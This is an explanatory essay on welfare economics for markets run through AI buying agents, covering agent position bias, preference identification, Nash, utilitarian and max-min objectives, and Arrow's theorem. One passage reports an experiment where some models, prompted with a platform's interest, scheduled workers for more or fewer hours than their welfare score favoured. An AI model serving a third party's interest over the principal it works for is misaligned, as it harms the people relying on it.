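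Agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received. Across the models, they did so in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality, though for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors the ratio was only 4.5. The ratio compares first proposals with third ones, so it doesn't show how much worse an early offer could be and still win. A designer who read these purchases as revealed preferences would conclude that people hiring a contractor care a great deal about a quick reply.

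### Demand without a customer

An agent's choices can look like a person's preferences even when nobody has told the agent what they want. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy something that would suit "a typical person" from a mock online shop displaying eight products in two rows of four. The researchers created 500 random layouts for each of eight categories, including toothpaste and washing machines, varying the products' positions, badges, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews.

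They then fitted a standard model of consumer choice. It gives each product j a score U(j), the sum of the effects of its position, badges, price and other features. The probability that the agent buys j is exp(U(j)) divided by the sum of exp(U) over all eight products. In the fitted model, the agents preferred cheaper products with better ratings and more reviews. A 1% price rise cut a small product's sales by 1.6% to 2.2%, broadly similar to estimates for human shoppers.

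The same method also puts a price on things that no shopper should care about. For Claude, being in the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score, and multiplying the price by m subtracts 1.623 × ln m. The two effects cancel when m = exp(1.224 / 1.623), or about 2.1. Taken as a revealed preference, this means the customer would pay about twice as much for a product because it was in the top row. The result for GPT-4.1 is nearly the same, while for Gemini 2.5 Flash the top row is worth only about 17% of the price.

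An "Overall Pick" badge also raised a product's chance of selection, from 10% to 24.3% with Claude, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini, while a "Sponsored" label reduced it slightly with all three. The agents may have had a reason to favor the badge, since a shop's recommendation could be evidence of quality. But the shop's operator can give the badge to any product it likes.

Updating a model could change its apparent tastes. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's preference moved from the bottom row to the top, and sales shifted between products that had not changed. Some choices were plain errors, as when Claude Sonnet 4 saw listings that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher and failed to choose the better one in 28.7% of trials.

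Position bias apparently depends on the setting as well as the model, so a designer can't measure each model's biases once and subtract them. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded strongly to position in this shop but showed almost no position bias among the search results in Magentic Marketplace. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, although telling them to prioritise price made them more price-sensitive. Both studies date from October 2025. Newer models may do better, but that too would change apparent demand without any change in what people want.

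Outcomes could correct some of these errors, since people return things they dislike, but only if people notice when they got a bad deal. In Project Deal, participants were about as satisfied with the weaker agent's deals as with the stronger one's.

### Two travellers and one booking

Even an agent that makes no mistakes can leave a designer uncertain about what its principal wants. Suppose Rosa cares mostly about quiet and Iris cares mostly about being near her meeting. Each sends an agent to choose among three hotels.

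| Hotel | Price | Worth to Rosa | Rosa's gain | Worth to Iris | Iris's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaza | $140 | $200 | $60 | $200 | $60 |
| Garden | $160 | $210 | $50 | $170 | $10 |
| Station | $170 | $180 | $10 | $215 | $45 |

Both agents correctly book the Plaza, and the two bookings look identical. Suppose the Plaza has to choose between soundproofing, which is worth $30 per stay to Rosa and $5 to Iris, and a shuttle bus, which is worth $5 to Rosa and $30 to Iris. If a share s of its guests are like Rosa and the rest are like Iris, the average advantage of soundproofing over the shuttle is 25s − 25(1 − s), or 50s − 25 dollars. The bookings are compatible with any s from 0 to 1, so no matter how many the Plaza receives at these prices, that average could be anything from −$25 to $25.

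If the Plaza charged $160 instead, Rosa's agent would switch to the Garden and Iris's to the Station, so we could tell how many guests there were of each type by counting how many the Plaza lost to each hotel.

Gupta (2026), in *The Delegation Blind Spot*, uses a similar pair of hotel guests and gives the general condition. Let A be a table with a column for each type of customer and a row for each action that the platform records. Each entry is the probability that an agent for that type takes that action. Let d list how much the proposed change is worth to each type. The records determine the average value of the change, whatever the mix of customers, if and only if the actions can be scored so that each type's average score equals what the change is worth to that type. In symbols, d = Aᵀv, where v lists the scores, one for each action. At $140, agents for both types always take the same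 action, so both types must get the same score, and no score can equal both 25 and −25. At $160, a score of 25 for the Garden and −25 for the Station works.

The same thing can happen when people book for themselves, and Gupta doesn't claim that delegation causes it. But delegation may make it worse, because a person who browses leaves other traces, such as a search filter for quiet rooms, which a platform may not see when an agent does the searching.

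To see how much records would reveal in practice, he had GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano make 4,800 choices for invented customers. Mini found the best option 73% of the time and Nano 56%. In 18 comparisons for each model, the model's choices never settled which of two product investments customers would value more. The choices of a program that always picked the best option did not settle any of the comparisons either. In a smaller follow-up, he had the models report which attribute mattered most to the customer. These reports settled three of nine comparisons, while reading the preferences from the agent's input settled seven.

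This is a preprint by a single author who worked with heavy AI assistance, and it involves no real customers. The main experiment also doesn't show whether the choices carry no information or the samples were too small. But the follow-up suggests an easy remedy. If a customer has told her agent that she wants quiet, the platform could ask permission to record that instead of trying to infer it from her bookings.

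### Why small changes stop being harmless

The envelope theorem lets economists judge small changes in a price or tax without knowing everyone's preferences in detail. If a person is already doing what is best for her, a slight change in her behaviour barely affects her welfare, just as a small step at the top of a hill barely changes one's height. An analyst can therefore count what the tax costs her directly and ignore how adjusting to it affects her.

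*Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) examines what happens to this shortcut when an agent recommends or sets a person's working hours. Suppose a person's loss in dollars is half the square of the gap between their actual and ideal weekly hours. Nadia's ideal is 40 hours, Tom's is 30 and Lucy's is 50, but their agents schedule 40 hours for all three. After a small tax rise, each agent cuts one hour. Leaving aside the tax, Nadia loses $0.50. Tom's loss shrinks from $50 to $40.50, so he gains $9.50. Lucy's loss grows from $50 to $60.50, so she is $10.50 worse off.

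If the agents cut half an hour instead, Nadia's loss falls to a quarter, about 13 cents, while Tom's gain falls only by about half, to $4.88. As the cut gets smaller, Nadia's loss becomes negligible relative to the size of the cut, but Tom's gain doesn't. Economists call her loss second-order and his gain first-order.

Zhang and colleagues call the slope at the agent's choice the marginal execution wedge and write it as ξ = U_c(1 − T′) + U_ℓ/θ. The first term is the value to the worker of what she keeps from another dollar of earnings, where U_c is what a dollar of spending is worth to her and T′ is the tax rate on additional income. The second is the burden of earning that dollar, where U_ℓ is the effect of another hour's work on her welfare (a negative number) and θ is what she earns per hour. The wedge is zero for Nadia, negative for Tom, who works too much, and positive for Lucy, who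 works too little.

A tax authority that sees only incomes can't tell these cases apart. The paper proves that two economies can have the same income distribution and the same response to a tax reform, even though the reform affects welfare differently in each. The calculation works again for small reforms if somebody can measure the wedge or at least put bounds on it.

The paper's experiment suggests that the wedge's direction shouldn't be assumed. Five AI models chose among 27 possible working weeks, each displayed with a welfare score. When told to act as a faithful assistant and maximise the score, they did so in all 450 runs. Other prompts, run 720 times per model, added a platform's interest in getting more work completed. Claude chose the highest-scoring week in 711 of those runs. GPT-mini chose too many hours in 196 runs and too few in 11, while GLM chose too many in 20 and too few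 in 65. The workers and their scores were artificial, so these numbers are weak evidence of how often real agents overwork people.

The same reasoning applies to a fee on purchases. If agents buy what their principals want, a small fee prevents only purchases that were barely worth making, so the designer can ignore them. If agents buy too much, preventing some purchases benefits the principals. If agents already miss worthwhile purchases, the fee does more harm than the usual calculation shows.

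### Objections that apply to faithful agents too

Even if an agent followed its principal's choices perfectly, the designer would still have to interpret those choices, and economists disagreed about what human choices reveal long before AI agents existed. In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. Someone who feels bad about other people's suffering, and would feel better if it stopped, acts from sympathy when she helps them. Someone acts from commitment when she does what she thinks is right even though she expects that another choice would leave her better off.

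Suppose a shopper tells her agent to buy only from firms that pay decent wages, and it pays $20 more for a coat to do so. Her willingness to pay now includes the $20, so total surplus treats the more expensive coat as worth at least that much more to her. If she acted from commitment, she may be $20 poorer and no happier. A designer could count her getting what she cared about as a gain, but would then be maximising what people value rather than their own welfare. Defining her welfare as whatever she chooses would avoid the problem only by making it impossible for anyone to choose against their own interests.

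In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to base welfare on people's choices while allowing for mistakes. One of their examples is an American visitor to London who looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right. His choice to step out doesn't show that he wanted to be hit. Under their proposal, analysts first set aside choices that they have good reason to think rest on a misunderstanding of the options. In the remaining choices, one option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available.

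Under their cautious rule, neither of two toothpastes counts as better if an agent buys whichever is in the top row, so the analyst learns nothing about which the customer would prefer. Setting aside the choices that depended on position would help, but identifying them takes randomised tests like those of Allouah and colleagues, because purchase records alone don't show which ones they were. A faithful agent that learns from a customer's past behaviour may also reproduce her errors, such as late-night orders that she mostly regrets and might not want repeated.

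Defenders of revealed preference can grant most of this and ask what should replace it. If a designer overrules people's choices, a platform, a model supplier or a regulator has to decide what is good for them. They know less about Rosa than she does, and some earn money from what she buys. The economist Robert Sugden has argued that people benefit from the opportunity to get whatever they may turn out to want, even if their preferences are not coherent. On this view, a designer should worry about closing off options rather than about whether people choose well.

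This seems a strong reason to defer to people, but it supports deferring to agents only so far as their choices express what their principals decided. Discounting a purchase that an agent made because of the page layout is not paternalistic towards the customer, since she chose neither the layout nor the agent's response to it. The argument applies more directly to what she did decide, such as a spending limit, a refusal to approve an order, or which agent to use. But respecting those decisions doesn't mean treating them as good measures of her welfare. When Ellis and Huang let people choose between an agent given their past choices and one given their instructions, only 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance.

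## Utilitarian, Nash and max-min objectives compared

A social welfare function ranks outcomes by combining the principals' gains. A designer who knew exactly how much every principal gained would still have to choose one. The utilitarian function is the sum of the gains, u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, where uᵢ is what principal i gains. Nash welfare is their product, u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ. The max-min rule ranks outcomes by the smallest gain, min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ).

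Suppose Hugo, Vera and Kim have each sent an agent to book a hotel room for the same weekend, and the market could allocate the rooms in three ways. The table shows each person's gain compared with having no booking.

| Allocation | Hugo | Vera | Kim | Sum | Product | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 | $30 | $2 | 92 | 3,600 | 2 |
| B | $40 | $28 | $12 | 80 | 13,440 | 12 |
| C | $20 | $18 | $16 | 54 | 5,760 | 16 |

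A has the largest sum, B the largest product and C the largest minimum. Moving from A to B costs Hugo and Vera $22 between them and gives Kim $10. Moving from B to C costs them another $30 and gives Kim only $4.

The three functions lead to different room assignments only because nobody can make side payments. If Hugo paid Kim $20 under A, the gains would be $40, $30 and $22, and nobody would be worse off than under B or C. If people could pay each other freely, a designer could choose A's rooms under any of the three objectives, and the choice of objective would affect only who pays whom. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) therefore concentrates on cases where cash compensation isn't feasible. Software agents could easily send the money, but a market that compensates people for poor bookings may attract people who only want the compensation.

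### One family with one parameter

All three functions belong to a family that the economist Anthony Atkinson studied in 1970. Its formula is

W(u) = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α),

where α is zero or more and measures aversion to inequality. When α is 0, W is the ordinary sum. When α is 1 the formula would divide by zero, so Σ log uᵢ replaces it, and this gives the same ranking as the product because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. As α grows without limit, the smallest gain dominates and the ranking approaches max-min. Engineers who share out network capacity use the same family under the name α-fairness.

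The parameter α sets how much more a dollar counts when it goes to someone who has gained less. An additional dollar for someone whose gain is u adds u^(−α) to welfare. If Vera's gain is twice Kim's, a dollar for Kim adds 2^α times as much as a dollar for Vera. The two dollars count equally when α is 0, but Kim's counts twice as much when α is 1 and 32 times as much when α is 5.

In the booking example, A ranks first when α is below about 0.38, C ranks first when α is above about 3.35, and B ranks first in between. A designer can therefore prefer B without committing to the Nash product in particular.

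Atkinson also showed how to express the cost of inequality in the original units, by finding the equal gain per person that would be just as good. For B, this is $26.67 when α is 0, $23.78 when α is 1 (the product), and $12 in the max-min limit. A designer who uses the product would give up to about 11% of B's total to remove its inequality.

### Comparing one person's gain with another's

So far we have counted a dollar the same whoever receives it. But suppose Hugo earns $120,000 a year, Vera $60,000 and Kim $20,000, and the designer thinks the good a dollar does is inversely proportional to the recipient's income. She would multiply Hugo's gains by 1, Vera's by 2 and Kim's by 6.

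| Allocation | Hugo | Vera | Kim | Sum | Product | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 12 | 132 | 43,200 | 12 |
| B | 40 | 56 | 72 | 168 | 161,280 | 40 |
| C | 20 | 36 | 96 | 152 | 69,120 | 20 |

Now B ranks first under all three functions. C loses its advantage under max-min because the smallest weighted gain in it belongs to Hugo.

The weights are interpersonal comparisons, meaning claims about how much a gain matters to one person relative to another. In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins argued that nobody can test such claims scientifically, and many economists have since tried to do without them. Adding up dollars without weights still makes a comparison, because it assumes that a dollar matters equally to Hugo and Kim. A designer who uses the sum has to compare the sizes of people's gains, and one who uses max-min has to know who is worse off than whom.

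The product requires neither comparison. The weights multiplied every product by 12, which left the ranking unchanged, as any positive weights would. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) calls this property scale-freeness. It holds because the ranking depends only on percentage changes in the gains. Moving from B to A raises Hugo's gain by 50% and Vera's by 7%, and reduces Kim's by 83%, whatever the units.

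Scale-freeness helps a designer who doesn't know anyone's income, but it also prevents her from favouring Kim because Kim is poor. To favour Kim, she could multiply people's whole incomes, including their gains from the booking, instead of the gains alone. Because the gains are tiny compared with the incomes, this produces almost exactly the weighted-sum ranking in the table above. A designer who says she maximises Nash welfare therefore needs to specify whether she is multiplying gains or whole incomes.

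### Harsanyi and the sacrifice of a few

The best-known argument for adding up gains is the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. He assumed that each person judges risky prospects by their expected utility, that the designer does the same for society, and that she is indifferent between two prospects whenever everybody else is. Under these conditions, her objective must be a weighted sum of people's utilities.

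Maximising the expected Nash product or the expected minimum can lead a designer to choose an option that everyone affected likes less. Suppose a coin flip gives either Hugo or Vera $9 and the other $1, and both care only about their expected gain. Each expects $5 from the flip, so both prefer it to a certain $4 each. But however the coin lands, the product of their gains is 9 and the minimum is 1, compared with 16 and 4 if each gets $4, so the designer would choose the certain $4. She could instead apply either function to their expected gains, but she would then choose the flip even though she ranks both of its possible results below $4 each.

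The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining an observer with an equal chance of being any of the people affected. That observer would expect $30.67 from A, $26.67 from B and $18 from C. Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem only describe people's choices between risky prospects, so the theorem doesn't show that a designer who adds them up is adding up welfare.

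The utilitarian sum is hardest to defend when a few people lose heavily so that many can gain a little. For example, a rule that gives 10,000 principals $1 each and costs one other person $9,000 raises total wealth by $1,000. Utilitarians reply that the designer should add up welfare, not dollars. If everyone starts with $30,000 and welfare is the natural logarithm of wealth, the loser's welfare falls by 0.357 while everyone else's rises by a total of 0.333, so a utilitarian would reject the rule.

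This reply makes such sacrifices rarer but doesn't eliminate them. If the loss were $8,000, the loser's welfare would fall by only 0.310 and the rule would pass. A designer who finds that unacceptable needs a limit on how much the market can harm any one person. Voluntary trade partly provides this limit because people can refuse a bad deal, but they usually can't refuse a change in the market's rules.

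### Nash's bargainers and their alternatives

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash studied two people who can both gain from an agreement but have to settle on which one. He proposed four conditions for a reasonable solution:

- No other agreement would make one person better off without making the other worse off.
- If their positions are identical, they gain the same amount.
- Changing the units of one person's utility doesn't change the agreement.
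- Removing options they wouldn't have chosen doesn't change it either.

Maximising the product of their gains is the only solution that satisfies all four, provided that any mixture of two possible outcomes is also possible. To prove this, we choose units so that each person gains exactly 1 at the point with the largest product. No possible outcome then has gains that total more than 2, because mixing a little of it with (1, 1) would produce a larger product. We then add every other outcome whose gains total 2 or less. The two people's positions in this larger problem are identical, so the first two conditions require (1, 1). Removing the added outcomes and returning to the original units doesn't change which outcome is chosen.

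Gains in this theory are relative to the no-agreement point, which is what each person would have if the negotiation failed. The bike from earlier is worth $80 to the buyer and $30 to its owner, so the product of their gains, (80 − p)(p − 30), is largest at a price of $55. If the buyer's agent finds a different bike that would give her a gain of $20, the product becomes (60 − p)(p − 30), which is largest at $45. The seller gets $10 less even though his bike is worth as much as before.

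This is a plausible prediction about bargaining, but it can give perverse results as a market objective. Suppose Kim has a non-refundable $20 train ticket that she can use only if she gets a room. Having no booking is now $20 worse for her, so her gain from each allocation is $20 larger than in the first table. The product is 39,600 for A and 35,840 for B. Because Kim has more to lose, maximising Nash welfare now selects A, the allocation that is worst for her.

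In 1979, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura offered a possible solution when they extended Nash's idea to a social welfare function for any number of people. They measured everyone's gains from a common origin, among the worst situations imaginable for everyone, so a good fallback no longer gives anyone an advantage. But someone has to choose the origin. Lowering everyone's starting point in the original example by $30 makes the product 172,800 for A and 170,520 for B, so A ranks first again. The lower the origin, the more closely the product's ranking resembles the sum's.

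Nash welfare also has a problem with zeros. If Kim gains nothing, the product is zero however much the others gain, so gains of $60, $30 and nothing rank below gains of $1, $1 and one cent. When somebody must get nothing, Caragiannis and colleagues first find the largest group of people who can all gain, then maximise the product within that group. Measuring gains over a year instead of a single weekend also helps, since few people would then have a total of exactly zero.

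### Rawls and the cost of a small improvement

The philosopher John Rawls is the usual source for the max-min rule. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own wealth, talents or social position. He thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, because they would have no basis for assigning probabilities, some outcomes could be intolerable, and a good guaranteed minimum would matter more to them than anything they might gain above it. The rule he proposed, the difference principle, is narrower than max-min and allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged.

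Like the parties in Rawls's original position, Harsanyi's observer doesn't know who she will be, but Harsanyi gives her equal odds of being anyone, so she maximizes average welfare instead of the minimum. The disagreement is largely about whether someone who knows nothing about her position should treat every position as equally likely and, if so, how cautious she should be.

The problem with max-min is that it sets no limit on how much others must give up for a small gain to the worst-off person. In the booking example, Hugo and Vera give up $30 so that Kim gains $4. A designer who followed the rule strictly would also have to approve if Hugo and Vera gave up $30,000 so that Kim gained one cent.

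Rawls replied to such objections that his principle is meant for a society's basic institutions, and that well-designed institutions are unlikely to produce such lopsided choices. This defence is reasonable, but it means his argument gives much less support to max-min in a booking market. He cared about people's prospects over a lifetime, and the person who gains least from one booking may be the richest person in the market. A designer who wants to follow Rawls should find out who is badly off overall, and may help them more by paying for better agents than by giving them better rooms.

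She could also choose a high but finite α. When α is 2, a designer starting from B would take up to about $8 from Hugo to give Kim one more dollar, so Kim gets strong but not unlimited priority.

### Envy over things that cannot be split

Many agent markets allocate things that can't be divided, such as rooms, appointments or delivery slots. Dworkin's envy test is too strict for these markets, because when two travellers want the same room, the one who doesn't get it will prefer the other's bundle. A weaker test, envy-freeness up to one good, allows envy as long as removing one item from the other person's bundle would end it.

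Suppose four identical lamps are each worth $30 to Hugo and $10 to Kim. Giving Hugo all four maximises the sum of their gains, but Kim would envy him even if he had one fewer. The max-min rule gives Kim three and Hugo one, so that each gains $30, but Hugo would envy Kim even if Kim had one fewer. The product of their gains is largest when each gets two lamps (60 × 20 = 1,200), and neither then envies the other.

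Caragiannis and colleagues proved that if each person's value for a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, any allocation that maximises Nash welfare is Pareto efficient and envy-free up to one good.

To see why, suppose an allocation fails the test, because Kim would still envy Hugo after the removal of any one of his items. Say she values her own bundle at a and Hugo's at b. Among his items that she values, choose the one with the lowest ratio of his value to hers, and let it be worth g to her. That item makes up at most g/b of his bundle's value to him. Giving it to Kim multiplies her gain by 1 + g/a and Hugo's by at least 1 − g/b. Since b is more than a + g, these two factors multiply to more than 1. The transfer raises the product, so the original allocation can't have maximised it.

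*Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Yuen and Suksompong, 2023) showed that, given mild technical conditions, no other rule that maximises a function of people's gains can guarantee this. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) found that the product is still the only such rule when the test is loosened to allow envy up to any fixed number of goods. The lamp example suggests why. With 400 lamps, the sum would give Hugo all of them and max-min would give Kim 300. Under both rules the envy grows with the number of lamps, so it eventually exceeds any fixed allowance.

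Spliddit, a website for dividing goods, has maximised the product of users' utilities since 2016. Each user distributes 1,000 points among the items. A user had noticed that the previous method could divide five equally valued items among three people as three, one and one. Maximising the product gives two, two and one. This is computationally hard in general, but the algorithm by Caragiannis and colleagues solved cases with 50 people and 150 items in under 30 seconds. A market with many thousands of agents would probably have to approximate, and an approximation can lose the fairness guarantee.

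The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, because it ignores how much the removed item is worth. If one person gets a house and the other a lamp, the allocation passes. A stricter version requires envy to disappear after removing any item, even the least valuable. *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2020) shows that maximizing the product of utilities ensures this when items have at most two possible values, but not when they have three or more. Adding up item values also doesn't work for a traveller who wants a flight only if she gets the hotel. And people may lie about their values. *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues) shows that truthfulness, fairness and efficiency conflict under additive preferences, though the product rule can provide all three when people either want an item or don't.

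The product is even more closely connected to markets when goods can be divided, as computing time can. If everyone has the same budget of play money and prices adjust until everything sells, the allocation maximises Nash welfare, at least when people's values are proportional to the amounts they receive. Nobody envies anyone else, since each person could have afforded any other person's bundle. Tomašev and colleagues use this idea in the equal-budget auction they propose for AI agents. A designer who adopts it has more or less chosen Nash welfare as her objective, provided the agents bid as their principals would want.

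### The price of fairness

Bertsimas and colleagues define the price of fairness as the fraction of the largest possible sum that is lost by using a fairer rule. In the booking example, it is 13% for B and 41% for C.

"The Price of Fairness" calculates how much of the largest possible total gain can be lost by maximizing the product of people's gains or the smallest gain instead of the sum. If everyone's largest possible gain is the same and outcomes can be mixed, the fraction lost among n people is at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for the product and 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min.

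| Number of people | Largest loss with the product | Largest loss with max-min |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 25% |
| 10 | 47% | 67% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

Suppose a network has two links, each able to carry one unit of data. Two customers need one link each, and a third needs both at once. The sum is largest, at 2 units, when the third customer gets nothing. Under max-min, everyone gets half a unit, for a total of 1.5, so the loss is exactly the 25% in the table. Maximizing the product gives the third customer a third of a unit and the others two-thirds each, for a loss of about 17%. Fairness lowers the total here because each unit sent for the third customer uses capacity that could have carried a unit for each of the other two.

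The bounds describe the worst case, and most markets may do much better. But Bertsimas et al. constructed examples with losses that were, on average, within about half a percentage point of the bounds. The loss can also be greater when people's largest possible gains differ, which is why the loss under C could be 41%. Hugo could gain up to $60 and Kim only up to $16. Bertsimas et al.'s general bound allows a loss of about 70% under max-min for three people with gains that unequal. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) refines these bounds for unequal gains.

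Calling the loss a "price" partly assumes the utilitarian view. The figure is the drop in the sum, so a designer who rejects the sum as an objective can reply that B is simply a better outcome than A. It is still useful for her to know how many dollars of gains her choice gives up.

### The AI Economist

Before language models could act as economic agents, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) at Salesforce tried optimising a social objective directly in a simulated economy. *The AI Economist* used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Simulated workers with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. Each worker learned to maximise its own utility, which rose with income and fell with labour. A planner learned to set tax rates for each income bracket, and the simulation divided the revenue equally among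 the workers.

One of the planner's objectives was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is total income, and equality is 1 minus a version of the Gini index, scaled so that equality is 0 when one person has everything. This objective resembles Nash welfare but isn't the same. With three people, it equals the middle amount plus twice the smallest, which gives 34 for A, 52 for B and 50 for C. The largest amount drops out, so giving Hugo another dollar wouldn't raise the score.

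The main comparison was with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates tax rates from the income distribution and how strongly incomes respond to taxes. The 2020 planner scored 16% higher than the Saez tax on equality times productivity. Compared with no taxes, the planner increased equality by 47% and reduced productivity by 11%.

In a second paper titled *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) reported smaller improvements over the Saez tax. With four workers, the gains were over 12% on equality times productivity and over 8% on an average of utilities weighted toward people with low incomes. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6% and 2%. In a simpler economy that matched Saez's assumptions, the planner learned almost the same taxes as his formula produces.

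The formula did worse in the larger simulation partly because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. When the planner raised a tax that only the most skilled builder paid, the builder bought less wood and stone, and the poorest workers earned less from selling them.

The choice of objective also affected which conventional tax scored higher. The Saez tax always beat a simplified version of the US federal schedule on the income-weighted average, but the US schedule often did better on equality times productivity.

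High earners learned to avoid tax by moving income from one year to another, though nobody had programmed them to. Suppose the rate is 50% on income between 40 and 160 coins and 10% on everything else. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 128 in total, but one who earns 320 in one year and nothing in the other pays 80. This works because the rate falls again at the top, and the workers didn't do it under the US schedule, where rates only rise. The planner, which learned its tax rates while the workers were learning to avoid them, still scored higher than the alternatives.

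The 2020 paper also tested its taxes on people recruited online. The taxes did about as well as the Saez tax on equality times productivity, so the 16% advantage found with simulated workers did not carry over. They did better than the Saez tax on income-weighted welfare. Zheng and colleagues say that the system isn't ready for real policy.

### Language models as allocators

More recent work, such as *TaxAgent* (2025), uses a language model as the planner. The paper reports that its planner produced the best social outcome of four tax systems in a simulation, including Saez's, by increasing equality without much loss of productivity. As with the AI Economist, that result depends on how the simulated people behave and how the experiment scores the outcome.

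A model that allocates goods without an explicit objective may still tend towards certain allocations. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' choices with human values, using tests that include envy-freeness, max-min and the utilitarian sum. It also measures the gap between the best-off and worst-off person, because in experiments by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe, people's sense of fairness depended heavily on reducing inequality. The gap is $58 for A, $28 for B and $4 for C. But minimising the gap doesn't always help the worst-off. If everyone got $3, there would be no gap, but all three travellers would be worse off than under C.

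Bargaining experiments don't settle which objective the models follow. The AI agents in the negotiation study described earlier split the surplus more evenly than theory predicted. This could reflect a preference for fairness, but when two people with equal fallbacks divide a fixed amount of money, an even split maximises both the product and the minimum, and every split has the same sum. An experiment would have to offer choices like A, B and C, where helping one person reduces the total, to tell whether a model was maximising the product, maximising the minimum or just splitting things evenly out of habit.

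## Whether a market should have one objective at all

Choosing between the sum, the product and the minimum presupposes that a market should maximise something. Economists and philosophers in one influential tradition disagree. They see a market as a framework that lets people with different ends deal with each other, and they think it needs no goal of its own.

### A framework for other people's ends

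The economist Friedrich Hayek defended this view in the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976). He thought "economy" was a misleading name for the market order, because an economy in the strict sense, such as a household or a firm, serves one set of ends. He preferred "catallaxy", from a Greek verb meaning to exchange. People in a catallaxy follow general rules about property, contracts and fraud, but don't otherwise have to agree on what matters.

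His main argument was that producers don't know enough to bring about a chosen distribution through the market. Each would have to know whom his work benefits and how well off everyone else is. Since nobody knows this, an authority that wants a particular distribution has to replace general rules with specific orders. A large platform today knows far more about its users than any producer did in 1976, but it still sees mostly their purchases, and two travellers who want quite different things can make identical bookings.

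Hayek was writing about whole societies. He contrasted the market order with an organisation, whose members serve a single system of ends. A marketplace owned by one firm has a good deal in common with an organisation, and the firm can change how it sorts hotels without totalitarian powers. His argument therefore counts more against a regulator who wants every agent market to produce the same distribution than against a designer who picks a goal for one market.

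The philosopher Robert Nozick made a related argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, money starts out distributed in whatever way seems just, and a million people then each choose to pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. He ends up $250,000 richer and the original distribution is gone, although everyone spent their own money as they liked. To restore it, somebody would have to forbid such payments or keep taking the proceeds. This is a bigger problem for a designer who maximises the product or the minimum than for one who maximises total surplus, since voluntary trades usually increase the surplus. The argument also relies on the fans knowing what they were paying for, whereas a seller whose agent sold his bike for $38 agreed to that price only by agreeing to use the agent.

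In *The community of advantage*, Sugden (2019) turns similar ideas into a standard for judging markets. He quotes the economist James Buchanan, who wrote that the market is "not a means toward the accomplishment of anything". Sugden argues that more opportunity is better for each person, so people collectively should have as much opportunity as possible to make any voluntary transactions they might want. He shows that a competitive market in equilibrium meets this standard, without assuming that anyone has coherent preferences. In an agent market, the standard would count against hiding listings or blocking outside agents without good reason, but it gives no grounds for choosing between $38 and $65 as the price of the bike.

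The principle that more opportunity is better is harder to apply when two markets offer different opportunities. Suppose one allows haggling but not returns, while the other allows returns but fixes prices. Neither offers everything the other does, so the principle doesn't rank them. *On Sugden's normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets* (Crettez, 2023) examines this difficulty, and Sugden has extended his criterion to compare economic regimes. *Taking psychology seriously* (Dold, van Emmerick and Fabian, 2025) calls the criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient.

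### What the code has to decide

Even so, market software has to list one hotel first and, when two agents request the last room, give it to one of them. This can make it seem as if the code already contains an objective and the designer can only decide whether to admit it.

A ranking produced by machine learning does have an objective, because engineers have to give the learning program a number to increase, such as completed bookings. Other rankings may not have one. A designer may sort a list by price simply because customers like such lists, even though anyone could describe the result as maximising cheapness. A lottery for the last room follows a principle about procedure, that each traveller should have the same chance, and doesn't maximise the travellers' total gain.

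The designer could also send every agent the full list of hotels in random order and let it rank them by what its principal wants. This comes closest to Hayek's picture. It would work better if agents read the whole list, but in the Magentic Marketplace experiments most agents contacted only a few of the businesses on a long list. It also can't settle who gets the last room when two principals want it, so the designer still needs a rule for when principals' choices conflict.

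### Arrow's theorem

She might hope to derive that rule from the principals' own rankings. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed why this is difficult. If there are at least three options and at least two people, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets all of these conditions:

- It works for any rankings that people might have.
- The group ranking covers every option and is consistent, so if X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X is above Z.
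- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- How the group ranks X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- There is no one person whose preferences always prevail.

Suppose Hugo, Vera and Kim vote on how their market should allocate the last room. Hugo has plenty of money but a slow agent, so he ranks an auction first, a lottery second and first-come, first-served last. Vera has a fast agent and prefers first-come, then the auction, then the lottery. Kim has little money and prefers the lottery, then first-come, then the auction. By two votes to one, the auction beats the lottery, the lottery beats first-come, and first-come beats the auction. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle and fails the second condition.

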